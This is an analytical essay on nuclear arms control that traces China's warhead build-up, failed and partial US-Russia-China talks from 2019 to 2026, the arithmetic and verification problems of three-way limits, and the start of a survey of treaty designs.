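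SIPRI expects the number of nuclear warheads worldwide to start rising in the coming years, according to the Odessa Journal. That could happen even without an arms race between Russia and the United States. The total has fallen since the Cold War mainly because the two countries dismantled old warheads faster than anyone deployed new ones. The United States dismantled more than 1,000 a year in the 1990s but only 69 in 2023, so even modest growth elsewhere could now outweigh the reductions.

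Two decisions due in 2027 will provide better evidence. In February, Russia will review its promise to observe the ceilings. Later in the year, the US Navy plans to retire the first of its old submarines and will have to decide how many warheads to put on the rest.

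## Attempts to bring China into limits, 2019 to 2026

China has never accepted a limit on the number of its nuclear weapons. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), it had about 290 warheads in 2019, and most of the missiles assigned to carry them could not reach the American mainland. China now has about 620 warheads. Since 2019 the United States has repeatedly tried to draw China into talks on limits, and has obtained one formal meeting between officials and one promise of a dialogue.

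### How fast the arsenal has grown

China has never published the size of its arsenal, so every figure is an outside estimate. The Pentagon gives one in most of its annual reports to Congress, and SIPRI does so for each January.

| Year | Pentagon's report | SIPRI, in January |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | 320 |
| 2022 | Over 400 | 350 |
| 2023 | Over 500 | 410 |
| 2024 | Over 600 | 500 |
| 2025 | Low 600s through 2024 | 600 |

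The Pentagon's estimate of China's warheads roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024, while SIPRI's nearly doubled between January 2020 and January 2025. Some of the growth in the American estimates may therefore come from warheads that China already had but analysts had missed. *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports that SIPRI's latest estimate is 620 and that SIPRI thinks China may be deploying more of its warheads.

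The two series are not fully independent, because SIPRI's numbers come from the team at the Federation of American Scientists, which takes the Pentagon's statements into account. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) also estimates 620 warheads, but the team can't get above 600 from the forces it can see without assigning up to 160 warheads, about a quarter of the total, to China's new missile silos. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of those silos. The team found no sign of widespread loading in images from several satellite companies. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) suggests that the Pentagon may have learned of the loading from spies or intercepted communications.

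China's new missile silos are easy to see. Since 2020 it has built 320 in three desert fields for solid-fuel ICBMs, and it is adding 30 in the mountains for larger liquid-fuel missiles. Kristensen and colleagues count 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States, though China may have assigned missiles to only about 300 of them. China could have as many ICBMs as Russia or the United States by the end of the decade, according to Breaking Defense (2025). It stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles.

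In 2021 the Pentagon projected that China could have 1,000 warheads by 2030, and it still expects China to pass that number. In 2022 it projected 1,500 by 2035, but its later reports omit that figure. Both projections appear simply to extend the recent growth rate. American forecasts have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but China fell far short. More recent forecasts have been too low. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying that China "has outpaced every previous estimate that we've made".

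China would have to add roughly 95 warheads a year to grow from 620 in mid-2026 to 1,000 by 2030. That is about the pace the Pentagon reported from 2022 to 2024. In December 2024 the Pentagon still described growth as consistent with the previous three years (Kuramitsu 2025, *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing*). A year later it reported "a slower rate of production", and SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 during 2025. If that slower pace continues, China will fall well short of 1,000, but these estimates are too uncertain to show whether production has really slowed.

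China probably has enough nuclear material for about 1,000 warheads. A much larger arsenal would require producing more. By some estimates, two reactors at Xiapu, on the coast opposite Taiwan, could produce 330 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 warheads at 4 kg each. China says the reactors are civilian, and some experts call them a very inefficient way to make weapons material. But China stopped reporting its separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency after 2017, which makes the civilian explanation harder to check.

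### Why China is building

Several American officials think China wants parity with the United States. Trump wrote in October 2025 that China would be "even within 5 years". To match the American stockpile of 3,700 in that time, China would have to add about 600 warheads a year, six times the fastest rate the Pentagon has reported. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that the expansion will lead to parity, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American total.

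General Thomas Bussiere, then deputy head of Strategic Command, answered in 2021 that the comparison was not "purely a numbers game" but depended on the forces each side had in the field and how ready they were. But China is further behind by that measure, because the United States has about 1,670 strategic warheads on missiles and at bomber bases, while most of China's are in storage.

Zhang offers a different explanation, based largely on Chinese-language sources. He argues that China has always fitted its nuclear force to whichever country its leaders saw as their main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped enlarging its force and producing nuclear material, even though it had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which was then close to being an ally. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United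 States as the main threat, and feared that an American first strike could destroy most of their small force and missile defences could stop the rest. Zhang dates the decision on the size of the new force to Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

If that date is right, neither Golden Dome nor the end of the INF Treaty caused the build-up, though both may help sustain it. China would also have decided on a larger force about three years before Washington began asking it to accept limits.

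The new silos fit Zhang's explanation well. They lie deeper inside China than nearly all its other ICBM bases, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. China previously had about 20 ICBM silos and will soon have about 370. An attacker that could not tell which silos were empty would need at least one warhead for each, which could use up almost all 400 warheads on America's land-based missiles. China has also built satellites that can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert commanders within three or four minutes. This could let China fire its missiles before they were destroyed.

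Other Chinese weapons fit Zhang's account less well. The Pentagon thinks China is probably seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, which would suit two types of accurate missile it has for use within Asia. Such warheads would be of little use to a country that wanted only to retaliate against American cities. They make more sense for fighting or threatening a limited nuclear war, perhaps over Taiwan. Kristensen and colleagues estimate, with some uncertainty, that China has assigned only about 100 warheads to regional missiles, so most of the build-up still looks like an effort to secure a second-strike capability against the United States. But whatever their reasons for the build-up, Chinese leaders might take more risks in a crisis if they no longer feared losing their arsenal.

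### The Vienna talks without China

In April 2019 Trump told his administration to seek a nuclear agreement covering both Russia and China. China's foreign ministry said in May that China would not take part in any three-way negotiation. Washington invited China again in 2020, this time to join the talks that Marshall Billingslea, Trump's new arms control envoy, was to hold with Sergei Ryabkov in Vienna that June. Billingslea argued that China should behave like a great power and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged it to negotiate on disarmament.

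China did not attend the meeting on 22 June. Before it began, Billingslea posted a photograph of empty seats behind Chinese flags and accused Beijing of hiding its build-up. Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, objected to the use of the flags. In July he said that China would gladly join the next day if the United States came down to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. SIPRI estimated that China had 320 warheads, so the United States would have had to cut its stockpile by more than 90% to match it.

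By the summer of 2020, the administration had spent more than a year demanding that China join an arms control agreement, and China showed no sign of agreeing. New START was due to expire in February 2021, and over that summer the administration stopped insisting that China join at the outset. Billingslea now wanted a political agreement with Russia that would cover every kind of warhead and that China could join later.

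### The freeze of October 2020

The two countries came close to such a deal in October. On 13 October Billingslea announced an agreement in principle to freeze both countries' warheads and extend New START for a short time, but Ryabkov denied it the same day. Three days later Putin proposed extending the treaty for at least a year without conditions. Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser, called an extension without a freeze a "non-starter". On 20 October the Russian foreign ministry accepted a one-year freeze as a political commitment, provided that Washington added no further demands.

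The State Department said it was ready to meet immediately to complete a "verifiable" agreement, but Moscow considered verification an additional demand. The two governments had agreed to freeze their warheads but had not settled what counted as a warhead, how many each side had, or how either could check.

These details mattered because the freeze would have been the first agreement between the two countries to limit stored and tactical warheads, which are the hardest to verify. Without declared totals, neither country could have known the other's limit. Even in March 2026, Strategic Command's estimate of Russia's total was about 200 warheads higher than the independent estimate, so Russia could have added that many during a freeze without anyone outside being able to prove it.

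The American election was two weeks away, and Joe Biden had said he would extend New START. Billingslea had warned in September that the United States would ask for more if Russia waited until after the vote, but that threat depended on Trump winning. After Trump lost, Russia could expect a five-year extension without a freeze or inspections of its warhead stocks, and it got one in February 2021.

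The attempt to include China "foundered in 2020", as Liang writes. The freeze failed because the United States and Russia could not agree on verification, although they had more experience of it than any other countries. The months spent on China had left them little time to resolve the dispute. China's absence did not prevent the freeze, because Washington had already agreed to go ahead without it.

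### One meeting in Washington

On 6 November 2023 American and Chinese officials held formal talks on nuclear arms control in Washington. China sent the head of its foreign ministry's arms control department. The Biden administration wanted to hear more about the Chinese build-up and to discuss practical steps to reduce the risk of war, but it did not propose a limit on warheads.

No second meeting followed. In July 2024 China broke off the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The State Department replied that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss nuclear weapons because of a separate dispute. The comparison was fair, since Russia had made talks depend on American policy in Ukraine.

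China took one step of the sort Washington had wanted in September 2024, when it notified the United States, France and some other countries before launching an ICBM into the Pacific, though it did not notify Japan or the Philippines. It has exchanged such notices with Russia under a formal agreement since 2009, so it does not object to them in principle. But the Pentagon reported in December 2025 that Beijing had "no appetite" for wider arms control talks, including talks on a similar arrangement with the United States.

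### The proposals of early 2026

In April 2026, at a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in New York, Christopher Yeaw said that the United States had given Russia and China detailed proposals for first steps on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. He said it had also put proposals to the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm that Washington had delivered anything in writing.

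These steps were more modest than the three-way limits Trump had sought in 2019. Transparency might mean declaring how many warheads a country has, and risk reduction covers measures such as hotlines and launch notices. China could have accepted either without giving up any weapons.

China had given its public answer on 6 February, in reply to DiNanno's speech in Geneva. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, said that China would not take part in nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage". But he urged Washington to "respond positively" to Putin's offer to keep the New START limits on the larger US and Russian arsenals for another year.

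### China's case and the American answer

Beijing gave its reasons in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office. The paper says that the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility to disarm. China promises in it never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and says it keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". China also wants all five recognised nuclear powers to promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*.

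China's argument about numbers is still strong. The United States has about six times as many warheads as China, and Russia has about seven times as many. But the gap is closing; by SIPRI's count, the American stockpile was about 12 times the size of China's in 2020. American officials reply that China cannot keep presenting itself as a small nuclear power while it builds faster than anyone else. Rubio said that arms control is impossible without China because its arsenal is growing so quickly.

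China has also changed its terms. In 1982 it told the United Nations that other nuclear states should join in once the two superpowers had stopped developing nuclear weapons and halved their arsenals. Both have since reduced their stockpiles by more than 80%, though neither has stopped developing new weapons. China now asks for further deep cuts but has not said publicly how deep. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* says that Beijing has used the "special and primary" formula to avoid serious discussions.

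China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first has some credibility, because a country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles would find a surprise attack difficult. But Chinese officials have said privately that China might use nuclear weapons if its nuclear forces were attacked with conventional weapons. The Pentagon believes Beijing would also consider using them first if defeat over Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule. Nobody can verify the promise, and it will become less convincing if China starts keeping missiles armed and ready to launch on warning. Washington has refused to make a similar promise, partly because its allies rely on the American nuclear threat to deter conventional attacks as well.

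The white paper does not define a "minimum" force. China called its arsenal the minimum when it had 290 warheads, and it still does with more than twice as many. Zhang's explanation could reconcile the two statements, since a country needs more weapons to be sure of retaliating against an enemy with better defences. By that reasoning, however, the minimum has no fixed upper limit. Zhang concludes that the size of China's future arsenal will depend heavily on which defences and first-strike weapons the United States builds.

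### Russia's demand to count Britain and France

Russia says that China must decide for itself whether to join talks, and that it will not press Beijing. If talks do widen, Russia wants them to include Britain and France. Ryabkov told Washington this in 2020, and Russia repeated the demand when it suspended New START in 2023.

The United States, Britain and France together stockpile about 4,200 warheads, roughly 500 of them British and French, which is close to Russia's 4,400. Britain and France have long resisted joining such talks, arguing that their forces are very small compared with those of the United States and Russia. China makes the same argument. The United States cannot easily accept it from its allies while rejecting it from China, although neither ally has expanded its arsenal on anything like China's scale.

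Russia also has reasons not to mind the Chinese build-up. Hans Kristensen told Breaking Defense that "one part of Russia likes" it because it helps Russia against the United States. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, has supplied the first load of fuel for one of the Xiapu reactors that the Pentagon expects to produce plutonium for Chinese warheads.

The *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published in May, objects to Golden Dome, American missiles based near the two countries' borders, and arrangements for stationing American nuclear weapons with allies. It says such policies create "hardly surmountable obstacles" to nuclear arms control. It does not propose a limit on either country's warheads.

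| Government | Position on wider talks | What it wants from others |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Wants talks with both Russia and China | Limits on all Russian warheads and on China's growth |
| Russia | Wants to talk to the United States first | A change in American policy, and Britain and France in any wider talks |
| China | Refuses disarmament talks "at this stage" | Deep American and Russian cuts first, and a five-power promise against first use |

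### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May. On the flight home he told reporters that he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi and "got a very positive response", though he did not want to say that anyone had made a commitment. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his account of the visit.

Both governments said they would build a "constructive" relationship "of strategic stability". Davenport points out that Beijing was using the phrase for the whole relationship, including trade and politics. So although the phrase suggests agreement about nuclear forces to a specialist, it was not evidence that Xi had agreed to discuss warheads.

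Taiwan also came up, and Trump said he was holding back an arms sale, which Reuters valued at $14 billion, and called it "a very good negotiating chip". Ronald Reagan had assured Taiwan in 1982 that the United States would not discuss such sales with Beijing, and Rubio insisted that American policy had not changed. China had ended the earlier nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan, so stopping them might remove its stated reason for staying away from talks, but China would still object to the unequal arsenals.

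Officials from the two countries met quietly on the sidelines of other meetings in 2026 to discuss the US allegation that China had conducted a nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Xi, Putin and Trump met for about 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. Their joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four numbered points. The first three cover reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and complaints about the International Criminal Court.

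The declaration's two-sentence fourth point covers nuclear weapons. In it, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula that Reagan and Gorbachev first adopted in 1985. They also said their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration sets no limit on any arsenal and does not specify when the dialogue will take place or who will attend.

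Trump had gone further in his opening remarks, saying that the three countries were "uniquely positioned to discuss how to reduce the number of nuclear weapons on Earth". The declaration promises to discuss reducing risks. It does not mention reducing weapons or promise talks on limits, so a dialogue that produced only a hotline would fulfil it.

The leaders' other remarks gave slightly more reason to think China's position might be changing. Xi said the world should eventually prohibit and destroy all nuclear weapons, but he did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China negotiates. That same morning, Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, the response is "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" He called this "a hard thing" to do.

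Xi's omission is weak evidence that China's position has changed. He was hosting a ceremonial meeting, and his government had restated the demand in February. Trump's account, if accurate, suggests that China still wants American cuts first and has now named a figure. That would help, because negotiators can bargain over a number more easily than over a "special and primary" responsibility. But the figure comes from Trump, and the declaration does not mention it.

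The effect of a 2,000-warhead cut would also depend heavily on which weapons counted. Taken from the military stockpile of 3,700, it would leave the United States with 1,700 warheads, still almost three times China's total. If retired warheads awaiting dismantlement counted, they could make up 1,342 of the 2,000, and the United States would not have to remove any warheads from its missiles. Dismantling 2,000 warheads would take 29 years at the 2023 rate of 69 a year.

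### Reactions to the summit

Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), called the nuclear passage "useful but woefully insufficient". He noted that in January 2022 the same three countries, with Britain and France, had also declared a desire to make progress on disarmament, which the Shenzhen text does not mention. The five have held a regular dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, which he said had produced no tangible results on arms control.

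Kimball is right that the 2022 wording was stronger, but it did little good, as Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month. In Shenzhen, the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers discussed the subject together in person, which was new. Putin said the meeting had helped them to "better understand one another", and Xi said that "as long as dialogue does not stop, doors remain open", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026).

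As a next step, Kimball proposes that all five powers freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Satellites could verify much of a freeze on launchers. But a freeze would lock in the inequality that China complains about, leaving it with one warhead for every six American ones and new silos that it could not fill. Beijing would probably refuse unless the United States also began cutting its forces.

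The next day, Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, although RIA Novosti reported that he also said the summit might become "a certain starting point". His remarks suggest that Moscow did not see the promised dialogue as the start of negotiations on limits. They do not strictly contradict the declaration, since governments can discuss nuclear risks without negotiating limits.

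A new American arms sale to Taiwan could give China a reason to walk out of even a dialogue limited to reducing risks, as it walked out of the talks of 2023. In their joint statement of May 2025, China and Russia said that joint work on reducing risks could not be "truly effective" while some participants encroached on the "core interests" of others, and China counts Taiwan among its core interests.

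By early December the three governments had not announced a date for the dialogue, and the Arms Control Association reported that the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China in any format. Trump and Xi could meet again later that month at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

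## Why limits are harder to agree among three powers than two

Most limits the United States and Russia agreed on after 1972 were equal. Equality was easy to define because each country measured its force against only one large rival. The growth of China's nuclear arsenal gives the United States a second, and what the United States might want in response can conflict with what Russia wants.

### The arithmetic

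Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China have together, and Russia wants as many as the United States. If *U*, *R* and *C* are the three arsenals, then

*U* = *R* + *C* and *R* = *U*.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *U* = *U* + *C*, so *C* = 0. Both demands can be met only if China has no nuclear weapons, whatever the size of the other two arsenals.

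Without an agreement, the same two demands produce an endless arms race, even if China added no warheads. Russia has about 4,400 warheads and China about 620, so the United States would need 5,020 to match their combined total, up from 3,700. Russia would then add 620 to catch up, and the United States would need another 620.

Russia's stated position makes the problem worse, because it wants the roughly 500 British and French warheads counted with the American ones. If Russia's arsenal must equal the American one plus those 500 (*R* = *U* + 500), and the American arsenal must equal Russia's and China's combined (*U* = *R* + *C*), then *C* = −500. The American and Russian demands would therefore conflict even if China disarmed completely.

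A deal becomes possible if someone accepts less. Suppose the United States settles for a share *s* of the combined Russian and Chinese total, while Russia still gets equality with the United States. The most China can have is then

*C* = *U* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*.

If the United States and Russia each have 3,700 warheads, and Washington accepts having 80% as many as Russia and China combined, China can have up to 925. That is more than it has today but fewer than the 1,000 the Pentagon expects it to have by 2030. The table shows how much the United States would have to concede as China's arsenal grew, with the US and Russian arsenals fixed at 3,700 each.

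| China's warheads | American arsenal as a share of the other two combined |
|---|---|
| 620 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 79% |
| 1,500 | 71% |
| 3,700 | 50% |

The American stockpile is only 74% of the combined Russian and Chinese total, because Russia's is larger than America's. If Russia came down to 3,700 warheads, China could grow to 1,320 before the American stockpile fell below 74% of the combined total. A deal would therefore require the United States to accept a stockpile well below that total, but no further below it in percentage terms than it is now.

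Russia could instead accept fewer warheads than the United States. If it accepted 80% of the American total, it would have 2,960, which would leave room for 740 Chinese warheads even if Washington insisted on matching the two countries' combined total. But Russia would have to give up 1,440 warheads, and it has no obvious reason to do that.

These sums assume that every American warhead threatens both rivals. In *Nuclear Strategic Parity in a Tripolar World*, Lowther and Cimbala suggest avoiding this by deploying some weapons whose range and location let them reach Russia or China but not both. Russia could then, in principle, ignore the American weapons in Asia. But the weapons meant for Russia would have to be close to it, and Moscow has objected to nearby American missiles for decades.

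### Does the United States have to match both?

Full matching is not American policy. The 2023 Strategic Posture Commission, a 12-member panel appointed equally by Republicans and Democrats, came closest to endorsing it. It warned that the United States was "on the cusp of having not one, but two nuclear peer adversaries". American planners had long sized their forces for a war with Russia and assumed that the remaining forces would deter China. The commission thought this would not work between 2027 and 2035, especially if one rival attacked a neighbour while the United States was fighting the other.

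The Strategic Posture Commission's report recommended preparing for more warheads on missiles, more bombers and submarines, and more tactical weapons, but it did not say how many. In *A Not-So-Strategic Posture Commission* (2023), Adam Mount of the Federation of American Scientists called the report "an arithmetic approach to the problem without the arithmetic", because it never specified which targets the United States had to threaten or how much damage would be enough to deter an attack. He also faulted it for ignoring the risk that a larger American force would make a crisis more dangerous.

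Lowther and Cimbala argue that the United States should match the combined arsenals of Russia, China and North Korea, expanding or shrinking its force as theirs change. They believe that the country with the smaller arsenal tends to back down in a crisis, and they prefer an arms race to American inferiority. In both of their imagined wars, Russia and China turn to small tactical weapons in Europe and Asia. The United States has some low-yield weapons it could use in reply, but Lowther and Cimbala think it could not match its rivals at each step of escalation. These examples support adding American tactical weapons, but they don't show that the United States needs a strategic force equal to its rivals' combined total. Lowther and Cimbala themselves say there is no evidence that either Russia or China is building a force able to disarm the United States.

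Other advocates of a larger force reject full matching. In his half of *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control in a Two-Nuclear-Peer Environment* (Weaver and Woolf, 2024), Greg Weaver calls for a new nuclear cruise missile on submarines and a fresh look at the size of the arsenal. But he doubts that any of his goals would require as many deployed strategic warheads as Russia and China have together. He argues that a joint Russian and Chinese first strike would add little to the danger because each country alone will be able to hit every American target it can locate. Several experts, in a set of strategies republished by The Republic of Agora (2023), also agreed that the United States need not match the combined total.

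The case against matching is strongest for a second-strike force. If American planners wanted to be able to destroy 200 targets in Russia and 150 in China after absorbing an attack, they would need 350 surviving warheads, plus some spares. American submarines carry about 970 warheads, so around 485 would survive if half the submarines were safely at sea. A second rival raises the requirement by adding targets, but the 150 warheads for China would be enough whether China had 600 warheads or 1,500.

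The combined number of Russian and Chinese warheads would matter a great deal if the two countries could narrow each US submarine's position to a small area of ocean, because they could then saturate that area with warheads. Weaver treats this as a possible future breakthrough.

The number of warheads the United States needs also rises with its rivals' forces if it targets those forces, a policy called counterforce. China has recently built or is still building 350 silos. Assigning one American warhead to each would take 350 more warheads, and assigning two would take 700. The increase depends on the number of targets, because destroying a silo takes the same number of American warheads whether its missile carries one warhead or ten. The combined total of Russian and Chinese warheads is therefore a poor guide to how many the United States needs for counterforce.

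In *Optimal Deterrence*, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should abandon counterforce, the targeting of an enemy's nuclear forces, because it could not spare the country from devastation. Mobile missiles can hide in tunnels and under bridges, missiles in silos can launch before American warheads arrive, and both Russia and China can build more. He would instead target conventional forces and the industry that supports them, and he thinks the existing arsenal can do this against both countries at once.

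Critics object to what would replace counterforce. *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia* (Glaser, Acton and Fetter, 2023) made an earlier version of the argument, which Mount read as a proposal to target civilian infrastructure and said conflicted with the American commitment to the laws of war. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), would go further and allow the United States to threaten cities in the most extreme cases. They call the present policy a fiction, because a massive strike on military targets would kill millions of civilians anyway. Acton's newer list excludes deliberate attacks on the population, but he too expects hundreds of millions of deaths in an all-out war.

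The National Interest's *America Must Prepare for the Coming Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* takes a middle position, proposing a force that could survive an attack by one rival, retaliate, and still deter the other. That standard may require some growth, but much less than full matching would.

The evidence therefore suggests that the United States needs well under the combined Russian and Chinese total. Negotiators would still face a milder form of the problem, because the United States will want more weapons than either country has as long as it practises counterforce against both. Acton thinks neither Russia nor China would sign a treaty allowing that. He also reports that some allied officials privately see American counterforce as part of their own protection, so a president who gave it up would have to persuade them as well as the Pentagon.

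### Why a rising power might wait

A state whose arsenal is growing may expect better terms later. A freeze this year would hold China to about 620 warheads. If China keeps building and reaches 1,000 by 2030, a freeze then would let it keep about 380 more, and the United States might offer more in return.

This gives China a reason to delay, but it does not make a deal impossible. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) analyses the bargaining in a formal model. In the model, a state arms because its rival will have to offer it more once the state is stronger. But arming is expensive for both sides, so the rival could offer some of those gains in advance and leave both better off. A state that expects better terms later must therefore be offered more to agree now.

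Nobody knows what China would want in exchange for limiting its weapons. Trump says China asked him to cut 2,000 American warheads, but Beijing has not confirmed this. Acton says Washington has not begun to consider what it would concede. The obvious concession is limits on missile defence, but he thinks the United States would almost certainly refuse them, and China might not accept limits on its own weapons even in return.

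Washington could also try to discourage China from waiting by expanding the US arsenal. If both arsenals grew at the same rate, China would gain no advantage by delaying. But Acton estimates that, beyond loading warheads already in storage, the United States could not expand much before the early 2040s. Another paper from the Atlantic Council concludes that a build-up offers no near-term bargaining leverage and that the United States should pursue arms control now. That is slightly overstated, since the United States could load stored warheads quickly and visibly. Still, Chinese planners already know those warheads exist, so loading them might not change their calculations much.

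The Soviet record fits the theory. In 1964 the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles, and talks on a freeze failed. By 1972 it had overtaken the United States in launchers, and it signed the SALT Interim Agreement. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement instead to satellites, which had by then made it possible to count missiles without inspectors. Both changes happened in the same eight years, so this case cannot show which mattered more.

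The evidence that China is waiting for a better bargain is weaker still, since its leaders have published nothing to show it. China also avoided nuclear limits for decades when its arsenal was small and growing slowly, so the present build-up cannot fully explain its refusal. In her half of the 2024 report, Amy Woolf argues more simply that China will not accept limits while it believes it needs a larger force. On her account, China could be building towards a level it considers safe, without any thought of negotiation.

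### What inspectors might learn

A state may refuse inspections even when it has no plan to cheat, because inspectors learn more than whether it is complying. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. An agreement must reveal enough to expose cheating but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

A simplified version of their model shows how the two requirements can clash. Suppose that a year of secret arming costs 2 units and has a 10% chance of producing an advantage worth 100. The expected gain is 10 − 2 = 8. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 20 to the cheat, which loses that benefit if it succeeds, because the new weapons then become obvious, or if it fails and inspectors catch it. If *p* is the chance that they catch it, cheating does not pay when

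20 × (0.1 + 0.9*p*) ≥ 8,

so *p* must be at least one in three. Now suppose that inspections thorough enough to reach one in three would also show the inspecting side how to destroy the other's missiles. The inspected state would refuse them, and weaker inspections would not deter cheating. No agreement is then possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the model implies that the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

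Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspectors because spies and newspapers could follow a ship that took years to build in an open yard. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have needed inspections because civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to bombers. Britain resisted inspections because its military stocks had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want foreigners to see the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it if it learned of the shortages.

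Negotiators can sometimes reduce the problem, as they did with the INF Treaty of 1987. The United States first demanded inspections at any time and place, then realised that Soviet inspectors would gain the same access to American factories. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, with a sensor at one Soviet plant that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders had also concluded that their generals were mostly hiding their own waste and incompetence.

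The theory predicts that a limit on China's silos would be easier to verify than a limit on its warheads, because satellites can detect silos. A warhead limit would be particularly hard to verify because China keeps nearly all of its warheads in storage. Under New START's rules, China might declare almost no warheads at a missile base, and inspectors would find almost none there, while several hundred sat in depots they had no right to enter. Checking the depots would require a kind of access that Russia and the United States never gave each other.

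It is uncertain whether fear of exposure drives Chinese policy. Coe and Vaynman did not study China, and historians have no Chinese equivalent of the British Cabinet papers. Lowther and Cimbala say that arms control conflicts with a Chinese strategy built on deception and surprise, and that the Communist Party has never allowed the openness arms control would need. Their account describes China's behaviour but does not show what China fears. The Soviet Union was also a closed state, yet it eventually admitted inspectors.

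### Why a small force needs more secrecy

Inspections can weaken a small nuclear force far more than a large one. If they helped an enemy locate 30 mobile missiles, a country with 400 would still have 370 hidden, but a country with 40 would have only 10 left to retaliate with. Uncertainty about the total also matters more for the smaller force, since an attacker that has found 40 missiles cannot safely strike if there may be 20 others.

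China's new silo-based missiles are better protected if an attacker cannot tell which silos are loaded. The attacker then has to aim at all of China's silos, about 370 once construction is finished. If inspectors revealed that only 120 held missiles, and which ones, an attack with one warhead per silo would need 120 warheads instead of 370. China could move its missiles afterwards, but under a treaty with regular updates it would have to report the moves.

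China could protect itself by declaring how many silos are loaded but not which ones. Other governments would then know the size of the force, but an attacker would still face the same 370 targets. Verifying the number would be harder, although inspectors could open a small random sample of silos without learning what the rest contain.

If China uses secrecy mainly to make up for having few weapons, it should become more open as its force grows. Lowther and Cimbala think it may do so once the expansion is complete, partly because a large arsenal intimidates others only if they know about it. So far China has shown little sign of this. It stopped reporting its separated plutonium after 2017, just as its build-up was starting, and outsiders learned of its missile silos from satellite photographs.

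China could be refusing limits today because it is waiting for better terms, fears inspectors or relies on secrecy, and its refusal alone cannot show which reason matters most. Its behaviour after its build-up slows will be better evidence. If China still rejects inspections once it has 1,000 or 1,500 warheads, the reason probably has more to do with its political system than with the size of its arsenal.

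David Trachtenberg is more pessimistic. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), he argues that meaningful agreements are impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order, while the United States uses arms control to preserve it. But the Soviet Union also wanted to change the existing order, and it still signed SALT, the INF Treaty and START I. Rivals can share an interest in avoiding a costly arms race or a surprise attack.

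### Five designs

Negotiators have several ways to deal with a third power that is absent or much smaller. These approaches differ in what negotiators offer China and how much they ask of it.

| Design | What China gets | What China must accept |
|---|---|---|
| American–Russian cap with a growth clause | Limits on both larger arsenals while it stays below a threshold | Nothing |
| Unequal ceilings | A legal right to grow to a set level | Formal inferiority and inspections |
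| Common ceiling with a free mix | Formal equality | Limits on its regional missiles |
| Launchers only | Formal equality, with no counting of warheads | A limit on silos, including empty ones |
| Risk reduction first | Warnings and a channel for use in a crisis | Very little |

One option is a cap with a growth clause, under which the United States and Russia would limit their own weapons but could add more if China passed an agreed level. This would answer Acton's concern that a treaty with Russia alone would make Washington worry more about China, because the US force would be fixed. The 1930 London Naval Treaty had a similar clause. France and Italy stayed out of part of that treaty, so Britain, the United States and Japan kept the right to exceed their limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened them. If one of the three did so, the other two could build in proportion.

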